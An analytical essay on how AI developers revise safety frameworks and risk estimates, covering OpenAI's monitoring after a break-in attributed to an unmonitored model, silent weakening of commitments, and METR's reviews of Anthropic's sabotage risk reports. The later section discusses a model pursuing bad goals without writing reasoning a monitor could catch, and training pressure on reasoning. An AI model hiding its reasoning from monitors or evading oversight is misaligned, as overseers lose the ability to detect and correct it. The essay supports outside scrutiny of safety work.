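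If a developer monitors only the models it considers dangerous, a model it wrongly considers safe produces no alarms, and the lack of alarms then seems to confirm that it is safe. Bank regulators avoid this by counting every bank's exceptions, including those of banks that report little risk. OpenAI has moved part of the way towards this approach and now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Someone still has to judge which models reach that level, but monitoring doesn't depend on first deciding that a particular model is dangerous.

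On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Most of the text dated from December 2023 and, in OpenAI's view, no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The rewrite was still only planned, so outsiders had no new text to examine.

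The break-in was one of two causes. The other was OpenAI's conclusion that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have reached the framework's critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI could have reached that conclusion without the break-in, since it was a judgement about what the model could do. It restricted work on Astra before it was sure, much as Anthropic had applied stricter protections before results on a biology test reached the threshold.

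These responses required more computing and interrupted training. The new monitoring examines every token that a model produces and is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI also paused, for about two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

Before the break-in, OpenAI would have had to pay for monitoring immediately, while most of the damage from leaving it out would fall on others. This gave the company a reason to believe an unmonitored model was safe, though it may have made an honest mistake, as the bankers who bought houses before the crash may have. After the break-in, the incentive reversed, because a second attack by an unmonitored model would have been very hard to excuse. However, rivals that kept training could benefit from OpenAI's caution.

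Anthropic published a new risk rating but changed its operations less than OpenAI did, although it later reported, in a post of 31 August, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI accepted delays and a large computing bill but published no estimate that readers could compare with an earlier one. Pachocki said of the episode that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". Spending a sixth of a training budget on monitoring is good evidence that OpenAI took the danger more seriously, but it doesn't show how much the company's estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe changed.

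### Evidence that pointed to less risk

All the revisions so far raised risk estimates after bad news. A developer that follows the evidence should also lower an estimate when a test turns out better than expected.

In February 2026, researchers published a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those who could not. The trial gave evidence on how much practical skill matters once someone has good written instructions, a question Anthropic had called unresolved in its February report. Anthropic's own earlier trial had found that Claude greatly improved people's written plans, but nobody in that trial had to carry one out.

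The percentages match four successes among 77 people with language models and five among 76 without. If the models made no difference, each success was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four of the nine came from the first group is about 24%. If the models doubled people's chances of success, about two-thirds of the successes should have come from that group, and the chance of exactly four is about 10%. The result is therefore about two and a half times as likely if the models made no difference as it is if they doubled the chances. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 29%.

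That is a real reduction, though far from a refutation. The trial provides even less evidence about smaller effects. The August report cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. That study may be the same trial, since participants could do better on separate steps without completing more of the whole task. A result of four successes out of nine is only 1.4 times as likely if the models have no effect as it is if they provide an uplift of that size. An uplift of 1.42 wouldn't worry thezvi much anyway, because he mainly fears models that let people do what they otherwise couldn't do at all.

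Anthropic didn't lower either of its biological ratings between February and August, and it had some good reasons not to. The trial used models from mid-2025, while the August ratings covered much stronger ones. A trial of novices is also a poor test of the threat from novel weapons, which Anthropic expects to come from better-resourced groups, some with expert help. In August the company thought its models might already significantly help such groups.

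Precaution is a weaker reason for leaving a risk estimate unchanged. It can justify keeping the filters on after an encouraging trial, because a mistake could kill so many people, but it doesn't justify keeping the old estimate.

Readers can't tell from the published ratings whether Anthropic gave the trial enough weight. Its rating for known weapons combines what people can learn from the models with how well the filters work. If Anthropic became less worried about the first and more worried about the second, readers would see only the increase in the combined rating. The rating also has little room to fall, since the scale has almost nothing below "very low but not negligible".

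Anthropic's separate forecast about jailbreaks is easier to check. In an earlier analysis, the company had expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10–20% of days. In February it reported that it knew of none in more than six months, and concluded that they were rare. Assuming, for illustration, that each jailbreak lasted ten days, the forecast would imply roughly two to four in six months, and the chance of seeing none would be between about 3% and 16%. The forecast was an upper limit and the company may have missed some, but the evidence did suggest a lower risk, and Anthropic revised its description of the risk accordingly. In the same passage, it admitted that it had taken longer than hoped to fix the jailbreaks it found privately.

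A lower estimate of biological risk would help a developer commercially. Filters cost money to run and block some legitimate research, which is why Anthropic grants exemptions to a life sciences company. But the developer would take most of the blame if an attack followed, and would get no credit for a correct estimate if no attack occurred. Employees who build the safeguards also have a professional interest in the threat remaining serious. Biologists and the patients waiting for their research lose if the estimate stays too high, but they have little say in it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. A company can relax its rules without publishing a lower estimate, which it would have to defend if something went wrong.

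## How AI developers revise their safety frameworks

When a developer relaxes a published rule in its safety framework, anyone can compare the old and new versions, but few readers do, because the frameworks are long and developers usually publish their own explanation of what has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much those explanations leave out.

### Counting unannounced changes

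Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and each developer's own account of its revisions. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by those seven. A commitment is any statement that the developer will or may do something.

A change is "material" if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the developer is bound, what it will disclose, or what happens after a given result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, while rewording a promise without weakening it is not. Zhu then asked what someone who read only the developer's account would learn. The change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the developer mentions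 the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its safety framework in 2025. It fully announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share of changes it failed to announce is therefore 57% (24/42) if partial announcements count as failures, and 24% (10/42) if they don't.

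Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. The other four were all by xAI, which published none. The table covers the eight.

| Type of change | Number | Silent, strict reading | Silent, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Newly added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

For about a third of the changes, developers mentioned the general subject but didn't say what had changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said how often it would publish risk reports, but not that it had dropped an older rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

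Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included and all counted as strengthenings, that share falls to just under half. Neither figure measures safety, because a new promise to publish a report may matter much less than an old promise to stop training.

The gap between 70% and 52% nearly disappears on the lenient reading, which makes it weaker evidence that companies hide bad news. Developers mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to say which way the weakened one had moved. The comparison also depends on only 54 strengthenings, two of them OpenAI's.

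### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and later checks, and Zhu decided the disputed cases. Two of the eight revisions are Anthropic's own. Two other Claude models classified a sample of changes as announced, partially announced or silent, and agreed with Zhu on 76% of them. After correcting for chance, that agreement is below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. They agreed with Zhu on 94% when they only had to decide whether a change was silent.

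When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. But the strict rate also depends on how finely the text is divided, and it fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

Eight revisions by six companies are too few to show which kinds of account work best. The 64% also excludes five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu treats their silent rate as zero, so including them would lower the average.

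### When a weaker rule follows from evidence

A company may have good reason to relax a rule in its safety framework, such as a test showing that a capability is less dangerous than it feared. If a company writes deliberately cautious rules while it knows little about the risks, it should expect to loosen more of them than it tightens as it learns. So if most revisions weaken a framework, the cause could be new evidence, commercial pressure or both.

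The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists some changes that look like learning. In 2024 the company stopped treating an early level of autonomous replication (an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without help) as an automatic trigger for its stricter ASL-3 protections. It had chosen that trigger before it understood the threat well, and after revising its risk model it thought the capability didn't require those protections. It also began testing models less often, because it had found in practice that a three-month schedule pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones.

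Anthropic's May 2025 change to its ASL-3 security standard is harder to judge. The company narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and activated ASL-3 the same month. It reasoned that a weapons catastrophe would more likely come from many users getting past the filters than from an employee stealing the model. That argument may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

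Developers also justify revisions with reasons that have little to do with how dangerous their systems are. They may say that they cannot keep a promise, that competitors have not made the same one, or that they are rewriting a rule to match the law.

### Anthropic's third version

Under its original safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

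Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and were slow to act on safety. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

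The first of these reasons is about evidence, and the other two are about politics and feasibility. None of them is that AI had turned out to be less dangerous. Uncertainty over whether a model has crossed a threshold is no reason to think it is safe. Anthropic says that it applied the safeguards anyway in such cases, and that the uncertainty mainly weakened its case for action by other companies and governments.

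In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. The argument is a kind of risk model, in which danger depends on the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. thezvi's charge that Anthropic broke its promises is based on that impression. Both can be right, since people may still rely on a promise that has an escape clause.

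Anthropic announced openly and at length that it had dropped the pause commitment, and its account of the revision's changes ran to more than 14,000 words. Zhu still counts 58 of the 86 material changes as silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to record in its changelog how the new version differs from the previous one. The changelog entry for version 3.0 describes it as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement.

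Version 3.0 does add a useful rule about revision. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to meet it. The rule would separate goals lowered because of new evidence from goals lowered because Anthropic missed them, if outsiders could tell why a goal had changed.

### Rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, in which case it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The first commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so an executive who wanted to avoid a delay could exaggerate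 how close the competition was without understating the danger.

OpenAI added its own clause about competitors in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is narrower. It says OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also disclose the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

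OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm when people can easily get help from a competitor's system. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker tries both systems and needs help from only one, and the systems block attackers independently. If each system blocks 90% of attackers, 19% get help. If OpenAI then lowers its rate to 50%, 55% get help. But if the competitor blocks only 20%, 82% get help even when OpenAI blocks 90%, and the same cut by OpenAI raises that figure only to 90%.

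An increase of eight percentage points may still mean many more attackers, and OpenAI decides whether the increase is "meaningful". Several companies could each judge the reduction in their own safeguards too small to matter while the combined effect was large. The requirement to stay more protective than the careless developer limits how far OpenAI can reduce its safeguards, but the most careless developer sets that limit.

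Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that none of OpenAI's safety promises were fixed and that competition governed its decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the clause as a response to changes in the risk from other companies' systems. OpenAI disclosed the clause in that announcement and in its list of twelve changes.

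OpenAI was less open about fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training. It said in a footnote that models derived from one it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold would ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless it had reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This wasn't among the twelve changes OpenAI listed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's list because it was incomplete. Zhu later tried to measure what Adler and thezvi had spotted by reading the document.

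OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies downgrading a risk just as AI systems get close to posing it. Such timing would be suspicious, because a rule barely constrains a company until a model is about to trigger it.

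### A threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An earlier version defined it as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, published in September 2025, removed the "2x" and the dates, and compared progress only with "historical rates". It also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used", so a model that could speed up research now meets the definition only once someone has used it that way.

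Zhu reports that DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds, and counts this change as a weakening that the company only partially announced. DeepMind's general explanation was that its framework would keep evolving with new research, outside advice and experience (Google DeepMind, 2025). This doesn't show whether "2x" had proved too low, too hard to measure or too likely to constrain the company.

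DeepMind's number was only an example, and removing it doesn't necessarily raise the threshold. DeepMind could decide that a 1.5-fold acceleration is "substantial" or that even a threefold one is not, and outsiders would have no fixed figure to hold it to. Anthropic kept a number in its policy, which treats a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. When Anthropic later reported that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, readers could compare that figure with the threshold.

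### What the law requires

California and the European Union now have rules on how developers must explain these revisions. Zhu compares the two:

| | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Large developers of the most advanced AI | Companies that have signed it |
| What they must provide | The modified framework and a justification for the change | The updated framework and a changelog explaining how and why it changed |
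| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days after a material modification | Five business days after an update |

Signatories to the EU code must also assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. California's law doesn't define a "material modification". A company could meet either requirement with a general statement, for instance that it had made its safeguards more flexible, without listing the promises it had weakened.

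The California law took effect on 1 January 2026. On the strict reading, 60% of changes in the three revisions before that date were silent, compared with 67% in the five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but they show no sign that it has made companies more open.

Law can also give developers a reason to loosen their own rules. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which the law allowed. It explained that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but didn't mention that the reviews would be less frequent.

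### Listing every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline may not be enough, though Zhu suggests it would automatically satisfy this duty. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes but didn't make the direction of two of them clear. A company could also hide a weakened promise among hundreds of punctuation corrections. Someone also has to decide which changes are material, and a company that wants to avoid attention could judge its own changes leniently.

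A good list of changes to safety frameworks would help outsiders test whether companies learn from evidence. They could check whether a company tightened its rules after incidents and loosened them after reassuring tests, or mostly loosened them shortly before releasing a model that would have triggered them. They could also compare how different companies changed similar rules after seeing the same public evidence.

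The list wouldn't show why a company made a change. A company that lowered its estimate of a risk and one that found the safeguard too expensive might record the same weakening. Readers could distinguish the two only if each entry gave the company's estimate of the risk before and after the change, the evidence that changed the estimate, and what would lead the company to restore the old rule. Even then, a biased company could give sincere reasons that happened to suit its interests.

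A list of changes would also leave out those a company should have made but didn't. By August 2026 OpenAI considered most of its framework out of date, but Zhu found no material change to it after April 2025, so a complete list of material changes for those sixteen months would have been empty.

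## Whether practitioners update more than theorists

A company's safety framework can stay the same for sixteen months while its employees change their minds about AI. Many people expect those who build and run AI systems to learn faster than those who write about them, because practitioners see what goes wrong and bear some of the consequences. A testable version of this claim is that, given the same evidence, people who bear the consequences of an error end up closer to the correct estimate than people who don't.

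Practitioners can update more than theorists without updating better. Suppose a practitioner and a theorist both give a risk a 10% chance, and an incident warrants multiplying the odds by four, which makes the risk about 31%. The theorist only doubles the odds and ends at 18%, while the practitioner multiplies them by eight and ends at 47%. The practitioner updated more, but both were off by a factor of two in the odds. Practitioners update better only if, over many such cases, their mistakes are smaller than theorists'.

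Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI practitioners update more than theorists. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of experts, an experiment with programmers, interviews with developers and a poll at a public lecture.

### A panel sorted by occupation

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has forecast AI's progress and effects about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. On questions that will soon have answers, panelists earn more for accurate forecasts, as measured by proper scoring rules.

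The industry group's forecasts don't stand out, which suggests that daily contact with AI systems doesn't change people's forecasts much. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of occupations on questions about AI progress. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and similarly found much less disagreement between the groups than within them.

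Occupation is a rough guide to who is a practitioner, since computer scientists vary in how much experimental work they do. The people with the most at stake were also less likely to answer. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a category that included anyone working on AI safety or existential risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the groups to correct for this, and the overall results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between the lab employees who responded and those who didn't.

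These surveys compare forecasts made at one time, so they can't show who revised their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes closer to showing this because it repeats a question asked nine months earlier. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a numerical scale. A 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, an 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and a 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

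| Group | Average, summer 2025 | Average, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts and halved the gap between them. They had underestimated AI progress by more in the 2022 tournament, so they may have had more to correct. Most superforecasters and members of the public don't work on AI, yet the superforecasters moved the most, while the public hardly moved despite bearing much of the physical risk. Practice at forecasting is a more plausible explanation for this difference than stakes. Nobody will know until 2040 whose revision was right.

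Many individual ratings also moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point, after nine months of the same public news. The institute didn't break the changes down by occupation, but it has the data to do so, and that would be the easiest available step towards testing the claim.

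The panel has tended to underestimate AI capabilities. In its first months, the median expert forecast a best score of 75% by 2030 on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between occupations, so the industry experts probably underestimated capabilities too.

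### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR measured whether practitioners were right about their own work, which the panel couldn't do. In a randomised trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

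Before the trial, the programmers' forecast was 43 percentage points from the truth. Afterwards their estimate was still 39 points off, so doing the work had corrected about a tenth of the error. Outsiders' forecasts were less accurate than the programmers' initial one. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%, both nearly 60 points off. The trial therefore provides some evidence that practitioners begin with better estimates, but very little that they learn quickly from experience.

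The programmers did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. METR could detect the slowdown only by assigning the tasks at random and averaging over all of them. A practitioner can be surrounded by outcomes and still lack the comparison that would correct her. Higher stakes wouldn't supply it, though they might persuade her to run an experiment of her own. (These programmers lost nothing by being slow, since METR paid them by the hour.)

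The result concerned tools from early 2025. In February 2026 METR reported a follow-up with newer tools. AI appeared to save 18% of the time for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out a slowdown. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. A single accurate estimate is poor evidence that someone updates well. Someone who had believed throughout that AI saved her 20% of her time would have been wrong in 2025 and perhaps about right a year later, without having learned anything.

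### Which risks developers pay attention to

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that use tools and act with limited supervision. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent do its job badly, 13 those that would put users off, 12 failures after release and 11 breaking regulations. The developers paid less attention to harms further from the product, such as job losses.

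The developers also described what held them back. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering effort safeguards required, 12 said safeguards made the agent less useful, and 10 said the work competed with business priorities. Fifteen said some risks were another team's responsibility or outside their own job. One called himself "the tech guy" and said regulatory matters were "not really my concern".

Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone changed an estimate. They interviewed people at one company who had already worked on reducing risks, so other developers may be less attentive. Even so, the interviews suggest that stakes could affect revision by influencing which evidence people look for. A developer who will be blamed if the agent gives wrong answers has a reason to count them. If nobody will blame her for a job lost at a customer's firm, she may never look for information that would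 change her mind about that risk. She could therefore update well on the first risk while keeping the view of the second that she had when she joined.

Even on the risks they cared about, developers couldn't always tell whether they were right. Ten had trouble assessing risks at all, and one who worked on a legal agent said there was almost no way to know which answers were correct. Another had stopped worrying much about one kind of error because, he said, larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". He revised his view in response to experience, but whether he was right to do so depends on how he had checked.

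### An evening at Harvard

People who already know a subject may change their views least when they hear an argument about it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled an audience at Harvard before and after a talk, discussion and questions, lasting about an hour in total, on whether advanced AI would kill everyone. The speaker was Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who co-wrote the study. Eighty-nine people answered both times, choosing among seven ranges of probability.

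| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change her estimate when she hears it again, so this result doesn't show that the experts were stubborn. The four groups had also started with similar estimates. The newcomers may have learned something, or they may have been swayed too much by a persuasive speaker. Kestin and Soares note that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after such a talk, though the poll was anonymous.

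The last row describes ten people, two of whom moved. Even if each had a 22% chance of moving up, like the people above them in the table, there was about an 8% chance that none would have moved up. "Expert" here also means someone who says she knows the arguments well, which may describe a theorist better than an engineer. And everyone that evening was responding to arguments, not outcomes, so the results don't show whether practitioners respond better to outcomes, which is their supposed advantage.

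### Too close or too far away

Sociologists have studied the related question of how people's certainty about a technology varies with their distance from it. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, describes a "certainty trough", in which uncertainty is lowest among people at a middle distance from the work. The engineers who produced the knowledge about missile accuracy were fairly uncertain because they knew how much judgement had gone into it. People who were committed to the missiles but relied on the engineers' figures were the least uncertain. Critics, including supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, were the most uncertain.

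A less certain person should revise more in response to the same evidence. In the reactor calculations, for instance, the analyst who gave the calculated rate less weight revised it more after the same accidents. If MacKenzie's pattern holds in AI, the people who run the tests should revise more readily than the executives and customers who read the results.

In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen drew on her observations of climate modellers and interviews with them and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found that modellers were sometimes worse than the people who used their models at seeing the models' faults. They had spent years on the models, their careers depended on them, and some came to treat the simulation almost as though it were the atmosphere. Scientists who worked mainly with weather observations could be more alert to errors. Lahsen also found it hard to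 say who counted as a model's producer, because a climate model has many components and most modellers use parts that others built.

AI development resembles Lahsen's case more than MacKenzie's simple picture in that a company building an agent on another developer's model produces one part of the system and takes the rest on trust. Both findings can be true of the same engineer, who may be rightly doubtful about the component she tests but too confident about the product her career depends on.

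### Data, jobs, horizons and losses

Even if practitioners' estimates proved more accurate, the cause might be their better access to data rather than their stakes. An engineer may read an internal incident report in March that the public first sees in August. In a survey that runs from January to September, she may look better at updating when she only had more evidence. If the survey covers only August, her estimate won't change, and she may look stubborn even though she revised it in March.

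People may also leave their jobs when their beliefs change. Suppose half of a company's staff put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and half at 30%, for an average of 17.5%. After an incident, everyone correctly doubles their odds, so the first half move to 9.5% and the second to 46%. If everyone in the second half then resigns, as Joe Benton did from Anthropic, the staff average falls to 9.5%. A survey of current staff would make them seem less worried than before, although every person had become more worried. Researchers can avoid this error by following the same people over time and keeping each person in their original group.

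Practitioners usually forecast nearer events than theorists do, so they may appear more responsive only because their questions are easier to learn about. The evidence they see at work may also have little bearing on the main disagreement. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, rather than different speeds of arrival. People who build AI systems learn a lot about what the systems can do, but much less about how an economy would respond to them.

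Different mistakes hurt different practitioners. An insurer that underestimates a risk charges too little and loses money. A sales manager loses business when a high estimate frightens off customers. If the insurer leans towards caution and the sales manager towards optimism, their average could be accurate even though both are biased. A researcher who surveyed them together as "practitioners" might conclude that stakes make people objective.

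### A study that could settle it

A good test would give both groups the same evidence and assign the stakes at random:

1. Recruit about 175 practitioners and 175 theorists, and choose questions that will have answers within months, such as how often a new AI system takes unauthorised actions in a specified test.
2. Ask everyone for an estimate, and for the estimate they would give after each possible result of a preliminary test.
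3. Show everyone the same unpublished preliminary results and ask again.
4. Within each group, randomly pay some people a flat fee, some for accuracy, and some for accuracy plus a bonus if the system turns out to be safe.
5. Compare the final estimates with what happens.

Comparing practitioners with theorists on the flat fee would show the effect of experience and everything else that comes with the job. Since the payment schemes were assigned at random, differences between them would show the effect of the stakes. If people paid for accuracy did no better than people on the flat fee, that would be evidence against the claim. With 175 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With the existing panel's 76 industry experts and 119 policy specialists, the difference would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations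 for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

The second step lets researchers check people against their own standards. If someone said that a bad result would raise her estimate from 2% to 10%, and she then moves only to 3%, she has under-reacted by her own account. Researchers can conclude this without agreeing on a likelihood ratio. METR (2025) has tried part of this approach with the Forecasting Research Institute, in a pilot survey that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would predict under several hypothetical conditions.

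The panel has begun to collect such answers about catastrophe itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In 2030 the institute could see which panelists had changed their forecasts as they said they would, and whether the industry experts were among them. It would first have to establish whether progress had been rapid. Panelists are asked to predict what share of the panel will say it was, which isn't the same as the probability of rapid progress. The institute revised its first report after readers pointed out that it had not clearly distinguished the two.

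A bonus in an experiment is tiny compared with the value of an employee's shares, so the study could miss effects that only large stakes produce. An AI company could look for these effects by comparing its security engineers with its product managers. Both groups can see the same test results, but a break-in would hurt the engineers most, while a delayed release would hurt the product managers most. If both groups recorded their risk estimates before and after each test, the company could compare those estimates with what happened after release.

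## Outside review, incident reporting and liability

An AI company that recorded its engineers' risk estimates before and after each test would learn about its own bias, but outsiders would learn about it only if the company shared the records. Reviewers, reporting laws and courts can get information out of a company, and they also change what it gains by looking for its own mistakes.

Suppose a company finds a mistake. Disclosing it costs the company D in lost sales, lawsuits and delays. If the company keeps quiet, outsiders find out anyway with probability q, and it then loses H. Disclosure is the cheaper choice if

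D < q × H

If disclosing a mistake would cost a company $100 million and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it otherwise, hiding it saves money on average unless discovery would cost more than $500 million. A company can also avoid accusations of hiding mistakes by not looking for them.

### What METR's reviews changed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with the pilot report by Bowman and colleagues on the models of summer 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft on 20 August, and the two sides exchanged comments and revisions until late October. METR sorted its objections by their effect on the report's conclusion. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change it, a "significant" one added real uncertainty, and a "critical" one would probably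 have changed it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the final 12 were new, so at least 12 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

A question from METR changed Anthropic's view of how it had trained its model. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic later found the same kind of error in the training of its 2026 models, so the question was worth asking again.

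METR agreed with the pilot report that the risk was very low. Its main doubt was whether a model could act on bad goals out of something like instinct, without writing down reasoning that a monitor could catch. This made METR slightly less confident, but it thought the models of that summer were too limited for the problem to matter much.

In May 2026 METR was harsher about the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was "very low", concluding that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support it. METR thought the survey of 16 employees was weak evidence because it was small, offered coarse answer choices and asked questions that people find hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

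That miscount barely affects the strength of the evidence. If 16 randomly chosen people all say no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still say yes, and with 15 people the figure is 18%. More seriously, Anthropic's argument did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers. METR still agreed with the rating, but it relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field, so readers who trusted only Anthropic's evidence would have had less reason to agree.

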